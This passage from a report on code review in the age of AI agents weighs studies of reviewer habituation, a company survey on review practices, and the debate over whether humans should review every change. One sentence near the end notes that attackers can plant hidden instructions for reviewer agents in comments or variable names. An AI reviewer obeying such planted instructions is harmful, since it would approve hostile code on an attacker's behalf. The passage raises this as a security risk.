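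Nobody has measured this effect directly, but two studies examine how closely people review agents' code, with conflicting results. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

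Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers got used to approving agents' work. But they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more and commented less because the code got better.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, which is normal for human-written pull requests. Yet in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

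Both trends may be real, since people could be looking at more of the agents' pull requests but examining each one less closely.

### How reviewers describe the change

Newman and colleagues asked code reviewers at one company how AI had changed their work. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom reviewed a great deal of code. They also received 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August 2026, from about 9% of the people they emailed. They do not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there.

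Of the 322 people who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% agreed that it had shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This is partly good, because reviewers who trust an agent to find small faults can concentrate on bigger ones. But 56% also said that they spent more effort checking whether a change solved the right problem, and 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain a change than before, compared with 26% who said less often. Reviewers were also less often as thorough as they wanted to be.

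In the survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had made their own reviews better, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't use it.

This correlation could arise even if the tools help, because programmers with more code to review may be more likely to adopt them. Suppose one programmer reviews 10 pull requests a week without AI, at an hour each, while a colleague reviews 30 with an AI tool that halves the time per review. Review takes the colleague 15 hours a week, down from 30 without the tool, but the colleague still finds it harder to keep up than the first programmer, who needs only 10. Interviewees did say they had turned to AI because of the volume of work. To measure the tool's effect, the company would have to give it to some reviewers at random and compare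 them with the rest.

The researchers also asked which other practices helped. The table shows the five that respondents chose most often, plus training.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change, by hand or with AI, before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and the decisions behind it | 36% | 26% |
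| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors ask for a review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The company provides training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

People could choose only practices they had come across, so the last column favours common ones. Few had experienced training sessions, but most of those few ranked them among the most helpful practices.

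These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices saved time or prevented defects. If authors let an agent act on an AI review before they submit a change, the agent may make needless edits, as some fixers did in Imbue's experiment.

### Should a person review every change?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that most changes should no longer require human review. Monperrus claims that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, and that people who review agents' code cannot keep up and provide only the appearance of safety. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. StrongDM goes further and forbids human review, while the Debian and OWASP guidelines require it for every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility.

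Monperrus presents no new data, and much of the evidence for agents' ability concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. Newer results partly support the claim. In the October 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 caught most of the bugs the original reviewers had missed, which is a good reason to add an agent. But it missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had found before the merge. A team that replaced its human reviewers with this agent would need another way to catch such bugs.

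In tests by Zeng and colleagues, repeated runs of the same model on the same code found different problems. This contradicts Monperrus's description of agents' reviews as "deterministic", which would mean that the same code always gets the same review.

The cost argument for agent review is strong if it covers only the review itself. An agent review costs between about $1 and $25, while developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, according to research that Monperrus cites. Human reviewers are also overloaded, as the company with the doubling target found.

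Monperrus also cites 2015 research concluding that code reviews at Microsoft rarely caught deep bugs and were more valuable for spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. This is a poor reason to remove people from review, because the AI reviewer that Zeng and colleagues tested missed most of people's requests to reorganise code. Human review probably catches some bugs too, since Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research linking low participation in review to more defects after release.

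Monperrus replies that teams should settle design in documents and separate meetings, not while reading each diff. But at the company Newman and colleagues studied, 44% of respondents said code authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Some teams there review design and code together in one pull request. If those teams stopped human review, a second person might never consider the design.

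The knowledge developers share through review is harder to replace. Monperrus expects agents to explain code on demand better than a busy colleague would, but an agent can only guess at reasons that nobody recorded. In the Microsoft researchers' survey, 62% said that review now feels less like mentoring. One interviewee was reluctant to automate review fully because it was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product. Monperrus accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Both take developers' time, which the cost comparison doesn't include.

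The case for compulsory human review also depends on the weak premise that whoever approves a change has checked it. A person who skims 40 pull requests a day can take the blame for a fault they had little chance of finding. If people must review every trivial change, they also have less time for the risky ones.

The author of a change can be responsible for it instead of a reviewer. At Meta, people can use RADAR for their own changes only if they take turns being on call for software failures. This gives them a reason to be careful even when no colleague reads the change.

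Public projects have a better reason to require human review, because they accept code from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions to a reviewer agent in a comment or a variable name, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this. A company that reviews only its own agents' code is less exposed to such attacks.

The evidence favors dividing review between agents and people by risk over using a single rule for every change. In the invoicing program, an agent could approve the removal of unused code once the tests pass. A person should still review a change to the early-payment discount, because they may know that the firm's offer includes day ten or that the existing function for bulk orders could do the same job.
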